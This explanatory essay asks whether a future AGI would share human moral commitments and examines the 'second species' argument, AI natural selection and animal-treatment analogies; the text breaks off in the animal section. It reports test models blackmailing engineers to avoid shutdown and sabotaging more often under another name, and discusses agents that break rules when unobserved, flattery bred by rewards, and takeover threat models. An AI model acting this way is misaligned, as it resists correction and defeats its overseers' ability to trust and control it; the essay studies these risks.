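# Whether a future AGI would share human commitments toward other minds, and the "different species" view of superintelligence

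## What it would mean for an AGI to share human commitments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows whether such a system would also adopt human norms, especially those about how to treat others. Some writers call AGI a second species on Earth and infer that humans would lose control of the future to it, as other animals lost it to humans. Others expect a system that learns from human writing to pick up human values as well as facts.

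An AGI's commitments matter because of the power it could hold. At present the weak get some protection from the values of the strong, and some from their own ability to vote, strike, sue or take their business elsewhere. If AIs come to hold most of the power, that second kind of protection could weaken, and the AIs' values may then determine how everyone else fares. Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* treats much of the risk from AI as a sharper form of a problem humans already have with each other, which is how agents with different values can share power. Animals would be affected too. Human commitments currently allow hens to be kept in battery cages, and an AI that copied those commitments exactly would leave them there.

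### The terms

Researchers define AGI in several ways, and whether a given system qualifies can depend on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories, and stronger systems have come out since. The ten abilities include cultural knowledge and theory of mind (working out what others think and feel), but none of them measures what a system wants, so a system could score 100% without caring about the minds it understands.

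*Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines full AGI more strictly, as a system that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. Autonomy matters here because a system that only answers questions has few chances to break a norm. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, finds that tests in the style of Hendrycks and colleagues omit autonomous agency.

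Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a system's level of ability is separate from its breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold. When Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Two months later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's AI model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that it was a strange superintelligence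 that still could not drive as well as a teenager, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Raj (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* called the hypothesis unsolved. Whether an AGI would share human commitments is a question that does not depend on whether AGI or superintelligence has already arrived.

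Other minds are any beings that may have experiences or interests, which includes people, animals and possibly AIs, since nobody has settled whether AIs have either. A commitment is a norm that an agent follows even when it would benefit from breaking it. For example, someone who has never had a reason to steal has not yet shown a commitment against stealing.

Commitments are either cultural, which vary between societies as dress codes do, or ethical, which are meant to bind everyone. Young children already see something like this difference. From the 1970s on, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked them about misdeeds such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether each act would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. By the age of four, most children said hitting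 would be wrong in both cases, but breaking a custom would no longer be wrong without the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* also records the main objection, from Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, who argue that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral, so Turiel's account of morality as harm, injustice and rights "does not travel well".

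Calling a commitment ethical therefore describes its content without settling whether it is true, and relativists think no code binds everyone. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, everything that any society regards as a morality includes some limit on harming at least some human beings. The limit need not be impartial, and a society may rank loyalty or purity above it. Humans therefore agree widely about protecting some people and much less about who else counts.

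### How developers train a model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run vast amounts of mostly human text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. At each point the network predicts the next word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. Predicting well requires not only grammar but also a great deal of knowledge about the world, including how people behave and what they condemn. The resulting network can continue a sermon, a murderer's confession or a story about a robot uprising, and it has no settled character of its own.

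Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with examples of the answers they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or another program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage shapes both how the model behaves and what it can do, such as whether it can finish a long programming job. But the scores normally depend on the model's behaviour rather than its motives, so a model that spares someone out of concern will score the same as one that does so because graders like it.

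### Four degrees of sharing a norm

An agent can share a norm by understanding it, acting on it, valuing it for its own sake, or still valuing it after gaining power or reflecting. For example, the norm "do not kill a helpless being for convenience" applies to a nurse alone on a night shift with an unconscious patient whose ventilator alarm keeps her awake.

An agent knows a norm, such as the one against murder, if it can recognize unfamiliar breaches of it and predict how people would judge them. This standard is easy to meet. Murderers usually meet it, which is why they conceal their crimes. A present chatbot meets it too, since it will condemn a nurse who murders a patient by switching off the ventilator and give reasons. A superintelligence would probably know the norm better than the nurse does, because any agent that wants to work with people, or deceive them, gains from predicting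 what will outrage them. So an observer can infer almost nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it knows the norm.

We can test whether an agent follows the norm by giving it a chance to gain by breaking it. Chatbots rarely have a life in their hands, as the nurse does, so researchers test them with fictional dilemmas. In an earlier round of these tests, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. In a sabotage test, a Claude model also misbehaved far more often when the story gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its good behaviour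 depended partly on being called Claude.

A superintelligence might follow the norm for years only because people could still switch it off. If it cared, it would keep following the norm after they no longer could. Testing for care means changing the situation until neither the rule nor the supervisor covers it, so that only concern for the patient would produce the right act, as when a nurse gets up to answer an alarm from a ward that is not hers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants its model to value, aims for this degree of commitment when it asks for "genuine care" over strict rules. It gives an example of how rules can fail to produce such care. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone brings up feelings, even when that does the person no good, may learn that it is the sort of entity that protects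 itself first.

Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence on the difference. Training on test-like dilemmas could improve a model's test scores without improving its behaviour on separate measures it had not been trained for. In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma, and the model gives advice and explains its reasons. Training on this dataset matched the improvement from test-like data with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better on a broader assessment. This is roughly what one would expect if the training had affected the reasons behind the behaviour. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the results don't show that a model feels anything for anybody. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorise its constitution without internalising it.

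Turiel's question to the children suggests a further test, which is to ask an agent whether killing the patient would still be wrong if the developer allowed it. An agent that answers no has mistaken an ethical commitment for a rule the developer can waive. But the question is a much weaker test for a chatbot than for a four-year-old, because the chatbot's training text contains a great deal of moral philosophy and child psychology, and a good answer may show only that it knows the norm. A researcher would have to give the model permission to kill the patient, perhaps in a simulated hospital, and see what it does.

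Keeping a norm means still holding it after gaining power or reflecting on it. Suppose the nurse comes to rule a country with no courts, no free press and no rival to fear. Some people in her place would go on sparing the helpless and some would not, and her record on the ward is weak evidence of which she would do. She might also change the norm on reflection, by making an exception for patients who will never wake or by extending it to animals she used to eat. She can revise the norm and still keep it, provided she doesn't stop considering the helpless being. The outcome with a superintelligence would depend on whether it kept the norm in this sense, but no present chatbot has held this kind of power, so there is no record of how one would use it.

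Keeping is also the hardest to observe beforehand, and better tests alone would not fix this, because an agent keeps a norm in this sense only when it could get away with breaking it. Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls such situations "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts in which the AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can study a system only where it is safe to do so, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to the dangerous case "on the first safety-critical try", as *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* puts it. If the system behaves badly there, people might not be able to run a second trial.

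Simulating power provides limited evidence, because a system capable enough to hold real power may also be capable enough to recognise a simulation, and one that follows the norm only for strategic reasons has a strong incentive to pass the test. People also cannot work out in advance what a much more capable mind will conclude on reflection. Developers can still gather some evidence by handing over small amounts of power and checking whether the system starts to depart from the norm, or by examining the network's internal workings for signs of a hidden plan. They can also avoid raising a system's abilities while widening its options, so that the system that gets the power is at least the one they tested. These measures narrow the gap between the safe case and the dangerous one but do not close it.

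### Like us, good, and safe for us

When people ask whether an AGI would "share our values," they may be asking whether it would be like us, good, or safe for us. It could be any one of these without being the others.

A tyrant can love his children, hold grudges, fear death and enjoy flattery like anyone else, and still be neither good nor safe. An AI with his psychology would be very human-like and also disastrous. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which looks to human social instincts as a starting point for AI design, concedes that human-like AGIs would still need good motives towards others, and that nobody yet knows what code would produce them. Even a decent person's flaws might be unsafe in some designs. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that in systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, human-like motives with minor flaws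 could be a problem, just as alien ones would.

A mind does not need to be like ours to be good, either. One with no childhood, no kin and no fear of death could still sincerely refuse to kill a helpless being for convenience. But it would not necessarily be safe for us. An AI might give every mind's interests equal weight, conclude that factory farming is the worst thing now happening on Earth, and take over the food supply to stop it. On some ethical views it would have done something good, but humans would have lost control of their food supply, with no way to check the AI's reasoning first.

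An obedient machine with no concern for anyone has the opposite profile. It never resists correction, accepts being switched off, and is safe for whoever gives the orders. But it would turn off the patient's ventilator if its owner found the alarm annoying, so calling a machine "safe for us" does not specify whom it protects.

Askell and colleagues treat safety and ethics as separate aims for Claude and generally put safety first when the two conflict. By safety they mean not undermining appropriate human oversight, which still allows Claude to refuse an immoral order. They give safety priority because training is imperfect and any given model could turn out to have harmful values, so people need to be able to find and correct the fault. This reasoning applies even to an AI with good values, because if it resisted correction out of confidence in them, people couldn't tell it apart from a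 bad AI that claimed the same confidence.

Evidence for one of these three claims is therefore only partial evidence for the others. Showing that an AGI would learn from us supports the claim that it would be like us. To be good, it would also have to pick up humans' better behavior, not just their common behavior. To be safe, it would have to keep what it learned even when nobody could stop it, or people would have to remain able to stop it.

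## The second species argument and what the word "species" adds

The second species argument concerns whether people would remain able to stop an AGI. The simplest version is that humans run the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, so something cleverer than humans would run it instead. The idea is older than the computer, and its proponents have expected very different behavior from the machines.

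### From Butler's letter to the "digital species"

Samuel Butler set the idea out in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines, tracing steamships back to the lever and watches back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people were building their own successor as master of the earth, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and produce their young. He allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, which would remove this protection, and he closed by urging readers to destroy every machine immediately. Two years later he wrote a second letter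 that treated machines as extensions of the human body instead of competitors, and in 1872 he used his ideas about machines in a novel, *Erewhon*.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, a prediction he took from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He thought that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He did not discuss what they would do once in control.

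The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans with apes instead of livestock. According to Gleiser (2014), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* begins with gorillas, whose survival depends on human goodwill. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate each of them from a common ancestor, so he inferred that the differences between their brains are fairly minor. Yet because of those differences, Kanzi's fate depends on humans, even though, pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man. Bostrom argued that chimpanzees have never flicked humanity's off switch because people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

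Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used the species comparison in *The Merge* to predict conflict. He wrote that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thought the best outcome was for humans and machines to merge, perhaps through electrodes in the brain or just through close friendship with a chatbot. The post is from 2017, although AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, dates it to 2015. Hudson (2017) replied to it in *We're not in the merge* on 7 December 2017, and The Nation (2026) also dates it to that year. Altman has since changed his wording. The Nation reports that in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

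In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem. He asked whether humans could keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than themselves. Richard Ngo named it the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and stated it most carefully. Carlsmith later reduced it to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

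Mustafa Suleyman (2024), the head of Microsoft AI, used the word more hopefully. In a TED talk he proposed thinking of AI as a new digital species, because "tool" implies something entirely under human control, and he predicted that AIs would become companions and partners. He told the audience not to take the metaphor too literally, and near the end he said that AI distils everything humans have created and so "isn't a new species at all".

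The same comparison has led different people to expect machines to be kind masters, rulers, rivals or friends. Their expectations differed because they made different assumptions about what the machines would want or need, though they roughly agreed on how powerful the machines would be.

### The argument in premises

Ngo defends the claim that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

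1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that the AIs will aim for outcomes people do not want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that some of the resulting goals may grow in scope when the system meets new situations. He also argues that human desires are complicated and that developers have only crude tools for shaping what an AI wants. In his view, whether misaligned AIs would then gain control depends on how fast development goes, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly they restrict them, and how well governments and companies cooperate. Ngo was most confident that people will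 build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He admits that he may have relied too much on thinking of AIs as people when he argued for large-scale goals.

AI Impacts reconstructs the argument differently, starting from the animals:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" arrives that surpasses humans in these abilities, people will no longer control what happens next, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost.
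3. AIs will overtake humans in these abilities and so become that "species".

The AI Impacts version makes its evidence explicit, so anyone can check whether intelligence explains who dominates whom, but it has no premise about goals. Ngo's version has one, and he uses the human example to illustrate what intelligence can do, not to derive a law. Objections to the animal evidence therefore weaken the AI Impacts version much more than Ngo's.

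### Does intelligence explain human dominance?

If cleverer species generally dominated less clever ones, there should be many examples. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an online forum, notes that chimpanzees have not reshaped their habitat for their own purposes, and that they share it with leopards and lions, which sometimes kill them. Humans seem to be the only good example of a smarter species dominating others. The post suggests that humans crossed a threshold no other animal has, and that nobody knows whether there is another one above us.

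This is a good objection to the general rule, but much of the argument still holds. Suppose the threshold is the ability to make long plans, build weapons and organise strangers. An AI that could do these things would already have passed it, so both sides in a contest with humans could plan and organise. We could then infer nothing about the result from how chimpanzees fare against leopards, or humans against chimpanzees. A closer comparison would be between human societies with very unequal technology, where the weaker side has often fared badly.

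"Cognitive ability" is also a broad term. AI Impacts notes that a pocket calculator is better than every human at sums but hasn't dominated anyone. Ngo avoids this problem by specifying the abilities that people use to maintain and exert control over the world, such as coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology. An AI would have to be better than people at things like negotiating treaties, running companies and keeping power stations working. But if AIs are better than people at everything that keeps people in control, it is hardly surprising that people might lose control, so the argument then depends mostly on whether AIs will become that capable.

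The most interesting objection is that individual intelligence did not produce human power. In the discussion below *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one reader summarises Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory, but humans are unusually good at copying one another, so each generation can add to what the last one knew. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died because they lacked the knowledge that let local people live there comfortably. The same reader doubts that a physics degree would help him make a bronze tool. Another quotes David Chapman, who writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the surge in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from people being born cleverer.

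If this is right, a brilliant machine on its own might be about as powerful as a brilliant castaway. But developers train AIs on a large part of what humanity has written down, so a new model starts with much of the knowledge that took humans thousands of years to accumulate. Developers can also run many copies of a trained model. In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview, Ngo says people underrate how much of human intelligence lies in culture rather than in individuals, and he expects the interactions between many AGIs to matter for the same reason. He asks listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. They would do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, although they would find it harder to run experiments in the physical world.

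The cultural explanation therefore suggests a different source for an AI's power, but doesn't show that the power would be small. It does weaken the claim that AIs would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Another reader in the same discussion argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and since humans already do, AIs could only do it faster. That seems right, but a competitor that did a century of research in a year could outcompete humans without having a new kind of mind.

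The more intelligent side doesn't win every contest, either. One commenter brings up the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to explain why animals so often back down instead of fighting to the death. Two animals want the same prize, worth *V*. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight loses *C* through injury. Doves give way to hawks. If *C* is larger than *V*, a large population settles at a proportion of *V*/*C* hawks, so when *C* is four times *V*, about a quarter of the animals are aggressive. In the version with two drivers heading for each other, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer one who can still swerve. But this works only when each side can hurt the other, so a chimpanzee couldn't use it against people. People could gain from such a standoff with an AI only while they could still do it serious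 harm, for example by cutting its power.

### Power and wants

AI Impacts states in a single premise both that humans will lose control of the future and that the future will lose most of its value. The second claim does not follow from the first. A patient under general anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but usually wakes up better off, because of what the surgeon wants and because hospitals and courts watch surgeons. Superior abilities could explain how an AI gained that kind of power over humans, but we could not infer from them whether it would help or harm us.

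In his talk, Bostrom first argues that a superintelligence could get what it wanted, then asks what it would want, which he says is the trickier question. He answers that high intelligence has no necessary connection with having a goal that people would find worthwhile. This supports the possibility of a bad outcome, but a further argument is needed to show that one is likely.

An AI would also have to want something on a large scale. Ngo observes that human success took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. An AI with superb abilities but no such drive might answer questions and never act on its own. A person with bad intentions could still use it to do harm, but that is a different risk from the one Ngo describes.

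The comparison with animals cannot supply either of these missing premises, because chimpanzees had no say in what humans would want, whereas developers have some say in what AIs will want. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a related comparison, in which people learn that aliens are on their way to Earth. With AI, he points out, we get to build the aliens. How reassuring this is depends on how well developers can shape what AIs want, and the history of apes is not evidence about that.

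### Are AIs a species in the biologist's sense?

Biologists themselves disagree about what a species is. Three of their definitions are useful here because each gives a different answer about AI.

The best-known definition of a species comes from the zoologist Ernst Mayr, who defined it as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. This definition is hard to apply to bacteria and other organisms that reproduce without mating, and to AIs for the same reason. The closest equivalent to mating is merging, in which engineers take two models that started out as the same model and average the numbers inside them. The result often has some of the skills of both, but merging rarely works on models with different internal layouts. If merging counted as breeding, each family of compatible models would be a separate species. But engineers can also train one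 model on text that another has produced, whatever its layout. Counting that as breeding would put all language models in one species, along with the humans whose text they learned from.

On a second definition, a species is a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants with its own history and future. AIs do have ancestors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. But animal lineages seldom rejoin once they have split, while engineers can combine two models or copy features from a competitor's. Engineers can also restore an earlier version of a model, which no one can do with an extinct species. In Turing's talk, a mechanic who thinks the learning machine has gone wrong may put it back in an earlier position and ask the teacher to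 repeat the lessons. AIs also lack a future of their own, because a company decides whether a model will have descendants and what they will be like. In this respect they are closer to a breed of dog than to a wild species. That would change if AIs began to design and pay for their successors without people.

The third definition groups organisms by ecological niche, meaning the resources they use and the way they live. It handles oaks better than Mayr's definition does, because different kinds of oak often hybridise yet remain distinct, each suited to its own conditions. It also fits AI better in one respect, since AIs need electricity, chips and cooling water, and increasingly compete with people for paid work. However, a model that steers a car and one that drafts contracts have very different niches, so the definition splits AIs up by occupation. People also currently provide everything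 these systems run on in exchange for their usefulness, roughly as farmers provide for dairy cows. If AIs came to run the mines, factories and power stations that sustain them, their niche would no longer require people, and Butler's reason for expecting kindness would no longer apply.

Today's AIs do not together form a second species under any of the definitions. This has limited importance, because a group of machines could take control of a power grid without meeting any biological definition of a species. But nobody can infer how AIs will behave by calling them a species.

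### What people hear in the word

Most people who call AI a species are probably picturing creatures that came from somewhere else, want the territory humans occupy, stick together, and have a nature nobody can change, rather than something like oaks.

Suleyman is right that developers made language models largely out of human writing, which gives the models a connection to us that a wild animal or a visiting alien would lack. But a model's familiar manner is weak evidence about what drives it. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed him. A man who helped to clean up the site said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AIs pose the opposite danger, because they will be wearing human costumes. Developers train them to seem human, and some AIs might also have reasons to seem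 more human than they are.

Altman predicts conflict only if the two species want the same thing and only one can have it. In nature, separate species often ignore or even feed one another, and Darwin thought the struggle was usually most severe between members of the same species, because they need the same food and face the same dangers. So if the word "species" predicts anything about AIs, it might be that similar AIs will compete hardest with each other. AIs and humans could compete for land and energy, but anyone predicting this would have to argue from the AIs' goals and how much land and energy those goals require.

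Belonging to the same species doesn't make animals loyal to one another either. Hendrycks describes male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals, which accounts for an estimated quarter of all cub deaths. AIs might still act together for other reasons. Identical copies of a model would probably share its goals, and Ngo says in Filan's interview that copies of the first AGI will be aligned if and only if the original is. But this argument applies only to copies, so it is no reason to expect an AI that manages one army's supplies to side with a different AI that manages the enemy's. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models favour other AIs, because calling them a species doesn't show that they do.

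Of the things the word "species" suggests about AI, a fixed nature is the furthest from the truth at present, because developers routinely change how a model behaves after they have built it. This also means that a careless or malicious person can change a model for the worse. The word also suggests that AIs will reproduce by default, since every animal species does. When the interviewer Chris Anderson suggested to Suleyman that a digital species could replicate in nanoseconds, producing any number of copies, Suleyman conceded that this was a weakness of the species framing. He said AIs would be able to replicate only if engineers deliberately gave them that ability, and he thought it very unlikely to emerge by accident. But an AI agent that could write software and rent computers might already have most of what it needs to copy itself, even if nobody had intended it to.

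### Natural selection among AIs

The strongest reason to keep using biological language comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He relies on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AIs meet all three without having DNA or being a species. Companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy some versions more than others. Hendrycks then argues that the AIs that spread best will tend to be selfish, and that competition will be strong enough for this tendency to outweigh developers' good intentions.

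Hendrycks's main example is a population of business agents with different rules. Some are told "don't break the law", while less responsible companies tell theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the second rule will rarely need to break the law, but they can when it is profitable, so on average they will do slightly better. Competitors will then copy them. He expects a similar advantage for AIs that only appear useful, are hard to switch off because a business depends on them, or gather influence, and none of this requires anyone to intend it.

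The Price equation, to which Hendrycks appeals, makes the process precise:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ measures a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, and $\Delta z$ is how much its copies differ from it in that trait. The bars mark averages. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made during copying.

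Suppose that out of 100 agents, 50 have the strict rule and 50 the loose one. Customers order 10 new copies for every 10 strict agents and 12 for every 10 loose ones. The next generation then has 50 strict agents and 60 loose ones, so the loose share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. After ten such rounds it reaches 86%. Now suppose that in every round developers find one in twelve of the new loose agents and retrain it to follow the strict rule. The second term then cancels the first, and the share stays at 50%. A modest amount of correction can therefore stop a small commercial advantage from transforming the population.

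But developers have to be able to tell which agents to correct. An agent whose rule is to avoid getting caught will behave just like a law-abiding one whenever it believes someone is watching.

#### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent systems if those systems happen to be harder to understand. The definition is broad enough to include combine harvesters, which spread across farms by putting labourers out of work.

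It is quite plausible that selfish AIs in this sense will spread. But Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", and this claim about motives doesn't follow from the broad definition. A harvester has no motives, and a helpful AI with excellent motives might put far more people out of work than a harvester did. The example of the loose rule comes closer to supporting the claim, because the agents with the advantage are those that will betray people when they benefit from it. How often they would benefit depends on how good the police, auditors and courts are.

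Hendrycks has some historical evidence that competition makes AI less safe. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Deep learning then became the leading approach and produced systems such as AlphaZero, which taught themselves and played far better, but their decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. This history suggests that people will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became less concerned about people, since Deep Blue had no such concern to begin with.

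#### The reply from breeding

Butler anticipated an obvious reply in his letter, remarking that "subservience to the use of man" had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. On this view, AI development is more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. People decide which models to train further, sell or delete, and they generally prefer obedient ones. Dogs show that such selection can produce an animal that is friendly to people. In terms of the Price equation, breeders influence both how many copies each kind leaves and how the copies change.

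The reply is right that selection doesn't automatically favour selfishness, because which traits spread depends on who is choosing. The current pace of AI development also makes it easier for people to do the choosing, as breeders do. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime, but today a leading model takes months to develop, and people make a decision about each release.

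However, breeders can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that when people reward a model for being right, they are in practice rewarding it for saying what they think is right, so they may end up breeding flatterers. Breeders also want different things. An army may want an AI that deceives the enemy, and a company under pressure may buy the agent with the loose rule because its competitor did. A careful developer cannot prevent this by breeding its own models well. Hendrycks grants that some developers will succeed in making altruistic AIs, but he predicts that less altruistic ones will outcompete them. He accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives this process, though it would have to be unprecedented. Finally, if AIs take over designing the next generation, the comparison with dog breeding will stop applying when people most need it.

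Breeding and natural selection are compatible accounts of AI development. Developers are breeding AIs while competing with one another, and the result depends on whether they can detect unwanted traits and reject them while staying competitive.

### The argument without the word

The second species argument doesn't depend on the word "species". People could lose control of the future if they build powerful agents whose own goals conflict with human goals and that are better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep control. Bostrom's point about the off switch doesn't depend on the word either, because an intelligent adversary can plan around an attempt to shut it down whatever category it belongs to. The same is true of the worry that people will come to depend on AIs too heavily to switch them off. Ngo doesn't use the word in his four premises, and he puts it in quotation marks when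 he introduces the argument.

The reason for preparing early still holds too. Ngo borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land sometime in the next century. People should put a lot of effort into preparing, even if they doubt the message or doubt that the aliens are hostile. Ngo warns against extending this argument to tiny probabilities. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, there would probably be some basic confusion in the concepts that people should sort out first.

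Other conclusions no longer follow when "species" is replaced with "powerful agents with their own goals." That description gives no reason to think that all AIs would be on one side, that they would want what humans have, that developers could not change them, or that they would treat humans as humans treat animals. Anyone who believes these things has to argue for them separately, based on how people build and use the systems.

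The substitute phrase, "agents with their own goals", also rests on assumptions. Ngo trusts the premise that AIs will be agents with large-scale goals less than any other in the argument, and people who regard AI as a normal technology would reject the phrase almost as firmly as "species". "Powerful systems that may act on goals of their own" would be more accurate.

Saying "agents" instead of "species" also has drawbacks. It directs attention to what individual systems want, while Hendrycks's argument is about which kinds of AI spread through a population, and its conclusion could hold even if most developers built well-behaved AIs. The word "species" also reminds people that they may be making creatures as well as competitors. Someone who sees AIs only as agents to defeat or control may never ask whether it could be wrong to mistreat one. Carlsmith regrets that people so often describe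 AI only as a "tool" or "competitor", and he would like to add "fellow creature", though he does not claim to know whether any AI is conscious.

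## Comparisons with how humans treat other animals

Many people who expect a superintelligence to treat humans badly point to how humans treat other animals. They are arguing by analogy, which means identifying the feature that produces an outcome in a known case and claiming that a new case shares it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by relaxing the muscle in their artery walls. Human arteries have the same muscle, so the drug will probably work in people. But if the drug instead acts on an enzyme that people lack, it will fail in people, however similar the two species are otherwise.

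Comparisons with animals use how humans treat other species to suggest how a superintelligence might treat humans. They often rest on the gap in intelligence, which helps explain why humans can treat animals as they do, but not why they treat some so differently from others. Humans are much cleverer than hens, bees and spaniels, yet they keep hens in cages, truck beehives to almond orchards and let spaniels sleep on the bed.

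| Treatment | What mainly drives it | Would an AGI share the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing habitat | People want the land and care little about what lives there | Yes, if it wanted a lot of land or energy and cared little about people |
| Factory farming | People want cheap food that animals' bodies produce | Probably not, though it might want human labour for a while |
| Conservation | Some people value wild animals, and sparing them is often cheap | Only if it valued humans |
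| Keeping pets | People enjoy the company of animals | Only if it valued human company |
| Mutualism | Each species gets something from the other that would cost more elsewhere | At first, while it needed people to run power stations and make chips |
| A mother's care | Instincts that evolved because they kept children alive | Only if developers could build in something similar |

### Extinction and habitat loss

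In the 1850s, the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts the wild total at 60 million tonnes. Humans make up 36% of all mammals by weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The wild figures are the least certain, but no plausible correction would raise the wild share to 10%.

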